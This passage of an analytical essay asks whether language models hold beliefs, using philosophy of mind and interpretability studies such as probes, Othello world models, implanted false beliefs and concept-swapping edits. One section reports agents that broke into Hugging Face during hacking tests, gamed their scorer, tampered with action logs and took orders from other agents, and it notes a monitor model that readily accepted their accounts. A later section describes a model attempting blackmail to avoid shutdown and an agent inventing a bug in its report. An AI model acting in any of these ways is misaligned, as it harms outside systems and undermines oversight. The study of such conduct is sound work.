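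The predictions still worked well for the best models when Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three kinds of problem and predicted decisions in the third. For those models, one direct question about probability also gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The weaker models were less consistent. Many needed a higher probability to say yes when the question was posed as a bet, though the stakes were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder think even these models may have degrees of belief that they don't reliably turn into numbers.

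In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, z is an intervening variable, because Smolin and Wilder calculate it wholly from the answers and leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. It still has empirical content. The idea that one quantity lies behind many kinds of behaviour could have turned out to be false, as it could have for Neal Miller's thirsty rats, and it was not much use for the weakest models. If someone claimed that the model has an internal state that carries z and produces the answers, z would become a hypothetical construct, and only experiments on activations could test that claim directly.

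The answers could agree without any such state. Every question about a patient came with the same details, and the model reasoned about them before each answer. It might have worked out the risk afresh each time and got much the same result, just as two separate thermometers in one room show the same temperature. On this explanation too, more capable models' answers would agree more often, because those models presumably make fewer mistakes. A behaviourist could then say that z is only a summary of how the model responds to the patient's details.

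In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case several times. The reasoning varied because the models pick tokens partly by chance. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the model for a probability several times. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probability reports that followed the same reasoning than from reports that followed different reasoning about the same case. So z depends on both the patient's details and how the model happened to reason about them.

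The written reasoning is therefore a causal intermediary. When it changes while the case and the question stay the same, the answers change too. Watson hoped to find thought in the movements of the throat, and Verplanck wrote of self-administered instructions. A chain of thought is very close to what they had in mind, and anyone can read it. But this does not show that the belief is the text. Differently worded reasoning can lead to the same probability, and the text affects the answer only through what the network does with it.

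### What moved OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one METR contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

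This is well supported as a description of a pattern. To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They warned newcomers not to look at their own flags too early, and tried to tamper with the records. All this makes sense if they wanted to know how to satisfy the scorer.

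The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. The way the scorer actually worked therefore can't explain what they did. We have to mention how they took it to work, and people find it hardest to do without the word "belief" in cases like this.

The agents' behaviour didn't fully fit this pattern. An agent that expected the scorer to read its record might also be expected to hide its reasoning, yet the agents showed no interest in doing so. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about it. Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to benefit the others. A wish to pass doesn't explain that very well, though some of these agents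 thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents tended to help their "peers". As with Dennett's Brown and Jones, two slightly different sets of motives may fit the behaviour about equally well.

If "motivated by" means an inner cause, the main evidence is what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. One agent considered making a fake record of its actions in the hope that the "scorer may prioritize it!" Smolin and Wilder's experiment suggests that such reasoning can affect what a model does next. But according to Smith and colleagues, a chain of thought is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its output. The best check would be to change the reasoning partway through and rerun the agent from there. The investigators could not do this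 with the main model involved because they had no way to run it.

The investigators also had too much text to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk as saying that the analysis was "very credulous", and reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. If the model tends to accept agents' accounts of why they acted, a count of those accounts is weaker evidence of the real causes than it looks.

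The third reading is that the agents were following instructions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, so they weren't just doing what OpenAI had asked. But the prompt explains more than it first seems to, because the agents had tasks to complete and some could not be completed honestly. They got their mistaken idea of the scorer from a published paper about the test. They also gave each other orders. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the thirty agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. An agent that joined the attack because another agent told it to may have had no interest in the scorer. In that case, the motive given in the report describes the group's project and the agents that led it better than it describes each of the 700.

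The LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage about an agent that learned of the attack but refused to join in, after reasoning that another agent was uploading malicious data. If it had the same task and had read the same messages as the agents that took part, the instructions can't explain why it behaved differently. The difference might be explained by its reasoning, or by the chance choice of tokens that led to that reasoning.

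None of this explains why the agents became so concerned with their scores. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Skinner would have approved, since he wanted behaviour explained by its history. But an investigator could also give new agents the same impossible tasks and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents handed in the flags and left other companies' computers alone, what agents believe about the scorer would look like a cause of the attack. However, the investigator would have changed that belief by changing the prompt, so a behaviourist could still say that only the prompt mattered.

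## Finding and changing belief-like states inside language models

A researcher can try to change what a language model believes without changing its prompt. She can run the same network twice on the same words and, the second time, change some of its activations partway through the calculation. If the answer changes, the prompt can't be the reason. Nobody can carry out this form of the intervention test on the woman with the umbrella.

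Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can see every weight and activation in a model, alter any of them precisely, and start each run with no memory of the last. But the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. To learn whether a man thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let him choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This works badly on a model because it cannot collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the network, which is difficult because a layer may compute thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token.

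### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a particular kind of information in a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher gives the network many true and false sentences, records the activations at one layer, and looks for a formula that separates the two groups. The probe receives only the activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imaginary network that has just two activations. Call them x and y, and suppose (the numbers here are invented) that

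s = 0.6x + 0.8y

is usually above zero for true sentences and below zero for false ones. For "Umbrellas help keep people dry", x is 2 and y is 1, so s is 2 and the probe classifies the sentence as true. The network then has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. It chooses the umbrella.

The researcher now changes x to −0.4 and y to −2.2 without changing the prompt. This makes s equal to −2, as it would be for a false sentence. She chose these values to keep another quantity, r = 0.6y − 0.8x, at −1. If the later layers choose the umbrella because s is high, the network may now choose the newspaper, which gives at least some protection. But they may choose it because r is low, where r reflects only how often the word "umbrella" occurs near "rain" in the training text. In that case, the network still chooses the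 umbrella.

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so it gives the same reading in both cases, and we cannot use it to tell which network we have.

A probe may also detect something other than what its designer intended. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently detected some feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

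### A board inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, reports the best-known early edit to a language model's activations. The researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games, in which players put down black and white discs and turn over the ones they trap. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Using probes, the researchers could tell from its activations which squares were black, white or empty. They then altered the activations until the probes classified one disc as the other colour. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the board with that disc flipped, although its list of moves had not changed.

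So the board state inside this network is a causal intermediary between the moves so far and the next prediction.

A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code for the same information. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Knowing this, they could control its predictions by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. So a simple probe may miss information that a network encodes in terms the researcher didn't think of.

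Researchers still disagree about how much such results show. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes language models trained on about 130,000 championship games and nearly 24 million synthetic ones, and concludes that they learn the structure of the game rather than just memorising patterns. *MetaOthello* (2026) calls the general question unsettled, and defines a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, such as the position on the board. A network could have such a representation without using it, so we need to edit the representation as well as probe for it. *MetaOthello* also varies the rules of the game, so that the same moves can lead to different boards and the network has to keep track of more than the moves.

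### When is an inner state a belief?

At any point in a game of Othello, there is one correct description of the board, and we know how a player should use it. It is harder to say what a belief about Paris should do inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

They call the first *accuracy*. If a state marks claims as true or false, it should mostly be right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn, because we want the model's beliefs to explain why it performs so well. They compare this with interpreting a stranger whose language we don't know. We start by assuming that he is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. However, "true" and "easy to check online" apply to nearly the same sentences in any set that researchers can use for testing,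 so accuracy alone will not show which of these two properties a probe has found.

*Coherence* means that the state should be logically consistent and should not depend on wording. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either sentence as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. Coherence is not enough by itself either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

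*Uniformity* requires the same code for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against it, because the direction separating true from false differed between plain sentences about cities and negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition mainly because it makes beliefs easier to find. That is a good reason to hope that uniformity holds, but it doesn't justify making it part of what a belief is. If a woman's brain stored facts about cities in one way and facts about numbers in another, we wouldn't conclude that she lacked beliefs about either.

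The last condition, *use*, is the one that edits can test. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true, then altered the activations that seemed to encode its truth and looked for a change in the answer. We can predict the effect of some edits. If we change the internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, the network should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". But, as Geach and Chisholm would have expected, we can't predict what a belief will do until we know the model's aims. More accurate beliefs would make an honest model more truthful and a dishonest one better at deceiving.

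Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no states that meet these conditions, and think it would then not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs. Someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that beliefs are dispositions would not draw that conclusion, because his account requires no particular inner code.

### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

A model's lasting beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, and researchers can change those too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how closely the implanted claims resembled the model's ordinary knowledge. Some were believable, such as that a well-known golfer had turned down an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their running example is the claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit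 rather than the usual 350.

The researchers tried three methods. The first was to put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of twenty versions. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights so that a given subject leads to a new answer. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents that fitted the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

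The researchers then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that believes the false baking temperature should use it when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating how much bakeries spend on maintenance. Models with the claim in the prompt and models trained on the documents generally did this, except in some cases where the claim was absurd. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

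The prompted and trained models differed more when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim. Those trained on the documents usually kept it unless it was very implausible, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate experiment with a different model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

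The trained and untrained models were asked the same questions, so the difference in their answers came from the weights. A behaviourist can say that 40,000 documents are just a longer instruction, but the researchers could still ask what this instruction had produced, and the answer was not always simple. A model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. This looks like one of Schwitzgebel's cases of half believing.

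AlphaEdit is closer to brain surgery, since it changes the model's weights without training it on documents. Its poor results are roughly what Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have predicted for a network that does not store each fact separately. But they are weak evidence that the model is such a network, because Slocum and colleagues had to break long stories into single-sentence edits to use the method.

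Slocum and colleagues trained a probe for truth on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the probe usually marked the false claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted models, unlike those trained on documents, gave up the claim when challenged. So this kind of probe does not distinguish a claim that a model goes along with for one conversation from one it will defend.

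A stricter test did find differences. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that separated true from false, including on subjects the probe had not trained on. They could pick out most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that wording. Slocum and colleagues are therefore right to warn against concluding that the model secretly knew it had been fooled.

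### Replacing a spider with an ant

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have since changed what a model is thinking about while it answers a question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either at once or later. For each layer, they used a thousand passages of text to estimate

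J = the average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the network calculates the probability of each next token. In words, J describes how a small change at the earlier layer typically affects the later one, at that point in the text or further on. From J they could work out a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. A change in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

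Researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, but the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged. For example, five units of spider and one of ant would become one of spider and five of ant. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

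On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains a little of "6". Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the network first represented the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

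A single edit could also change the answers to several questions. After a swap of "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active.

Another experiment shows that a real network can contain information without using it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still tell that a French sentence did not belong there. "Spanish" had been readable from the activations in all of these tasks,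 but only some of the answers depended on it.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say that such an experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Kosslyn's magnetic pulses slowed people down as they compared remembered stripes, but could not replace one set of stripes with another. Anthropic invited these comments on a study of its own models, so they are not quite an independent review. But the same collection includes a commentary by Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

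### A test, and a reason to be honest

Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to changing a belief or a motive. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about thirty words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With the same prompts, the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

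We would naturally say that the model had behaved well partly because it believed it was being tested. It had other reasons too, since even after the edit it still refused in most runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The edit was also less precise than this description suggests, because it removed a collection of concepts that might have helped the model notice more than the test, such as an executive who was bluffing.

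In the other experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and similar principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They then tested it without interrupting. The model had to write a progress report partway through a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. When the researchers removed directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

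Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so the removal does not make every version of the model less honest. It is less clear whether the training gave the model a motive to be honest or only made it more likely to consider honesty before it writes.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that researchers should try to settle questions of this kind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to explain what a system does. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method can find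 the concepts "spider", "legs" and "eight" but does not show how the model combines them.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, in which a program would record a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. Active attitudes would be in the activations, and standing ones in the weights. On that division, the spider experiment changes an occurrence, and the false documents about cakes change a disposition.

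He connects the project with a problem that David Lewis set in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson had restricted himself to facts about behaviour. Researchers who study a language model are in the position Lewis imagined, because they can look up every number in it, but they have found that they still have to do most of the work of interpreting the model.

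Chalmers's main argument for the project is that we can hardly understand what people do without mentioning their beliefs and desires, and that AI systems also seem to act on goals based on how they represent the world. The Churchlands would reply that belief and desire are crude everyday categories, and that we have no reason to expect a network's states to fit them. Chalmers partly agrees, since he expects researchers to refine the categories. He would also include "generalized" attitudes, which need not belong to a mind or have the structure of a sentence. On this view, as on McCarthy's, even a thermostat could have attitudes.

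An eliminativist could say that this concedes the argument. If the refined categories are very different from belief and desire, science has replaced them, as Paul Churchland predicted, and if a thermostat fits the refined categories, we learn little by hearing that a language model does too. The point about thermostats is fair, but the difference between representing something as a fact and having it as a goal may remain after much refinement, and researchers can look for it. They could try to change "the man chased the dog" into "the dog chased the man" inside a network without changing which concepts are active. They could also try to keep a proposition the same while changing it from something the model takes to be true into something it aims at. If these edits had the expected effects, Chalmers would have much better evidence than an analogy with people.

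### Physiology under a mental name

A behaviourist can object that activations are a network's physiology, so these experiments all belong to the first half of the 1977 dilemma. An engineer could describe the swap of France for China as a change to some lists of numbers, without mentioning countries.

Her description would be correct, but from it alone she would not expect the network to answer one question with "Beijing" and another with "Asia". She could find out by running the network, just as someone can find out where a glider goes in the Game of Life by calculating every cell. The changed answers are all true of China, and the researchers predicted them because they knew what the direction stood for.

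This is a good reason to describe the state by its content, but it doesn't follow that the state is a belief. The model that read a Spanish passage after the researchers had swapped in "French" described the passage as French and reasoned accordingly, but continued it in Spanish. It is hard to say whether the model believed that the passage was in French. Schwitzgebel might say that it half believed it, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that it stored the two claims in different places. We can also describe everything the experiment found without using the word "belief", by saying that the edit changed what the model reported and reasoned with, but not what it relied on to write the next sentence.

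### States the network never enters

An edit may mislead us about what normally causes a network's behaviour if it puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce. For example, "ant" is not normally strongly active at every word when a model processes text about an animal spinning webs. Similarly, an electric shock can make a dead frog's leg kick, which shows what the muscle can do but not what made the frog jump when it was alive.

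Gurnee and colleagues have a partial answer. They asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activations for each concept into a part made up of word directions and a remainder, and tried swapping each part, keeping the swaps equal in size. Swapping the first part put the new word among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent, although it contained over 90 per cent of the variation in the activations. So a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to change the answer.

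But this doesn't show that the edited states are normal. In the 192-trial test, doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so some answers changed only when the researchers made the swap stronger than a plain exchange.

A gentler method is to copy activations from another run. A researcher could give the network a question about ants, record its activations at one layer, and insert them while it processes the question about spiders. The network produced all the inserted activations itself, even if it would never combine them with the rest of the activations in the spider run. Gurnee and colleagues used this method, known as *activation patching*, to check a result about arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers, in that order. Patching showed that the activations mattered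 for the calculation at the same depths.

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with their Othello network and deliberately included boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The edits still worked, so the network seems to have had a general way of getting from a board to the legal moves, even for impossible boards. This is good evidence that the board state could guide its predictions, but the edits that gave possible boards are more relevant to whether it normally does.

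### Who has the belief?

Bennett and Hacker could accept all these results and still object to saying that a direction in a network believes that the Earth is round. Saying so would commit the mereological fallacy, with the belief ascribed to a list of numbers instead of a brain. The objection is correct but easy to answer, because Herrmann and Levinstein ascribe the belief to the model and not to the state inside it.

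The whole that has a belief is harder to identify in a chatbot than in a person. It might be the network, the assistant the network has learned to speak as, or a character the assistant is playing.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with the same network before it was trained as an assistant. In one prompt, a user said that he had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that his pain was gone. While the finished model was still reading his message, its directions for "unsafe" and "dangerous" were prominent. At the same point in the earlier network, the prominent directions were those for "pain", "now" and "feels". The assessment of danger thus seems to belong to the assistant and to have come with the later training.

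Researchers also had the finished model play forty characters, including a demon and a poet. The directions for "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often active at the start of its turn, though not when it was speaking as Claude. If these directions are active while a model plays someone who thinks the Earth is flat, we have some reason to say that the character has this belief and the assistant does not. To test whether the directions affect the model's behaviour, researchers could remove them without changing the prompt, then tell the model to stop acting and ask it what shape the Earth is.
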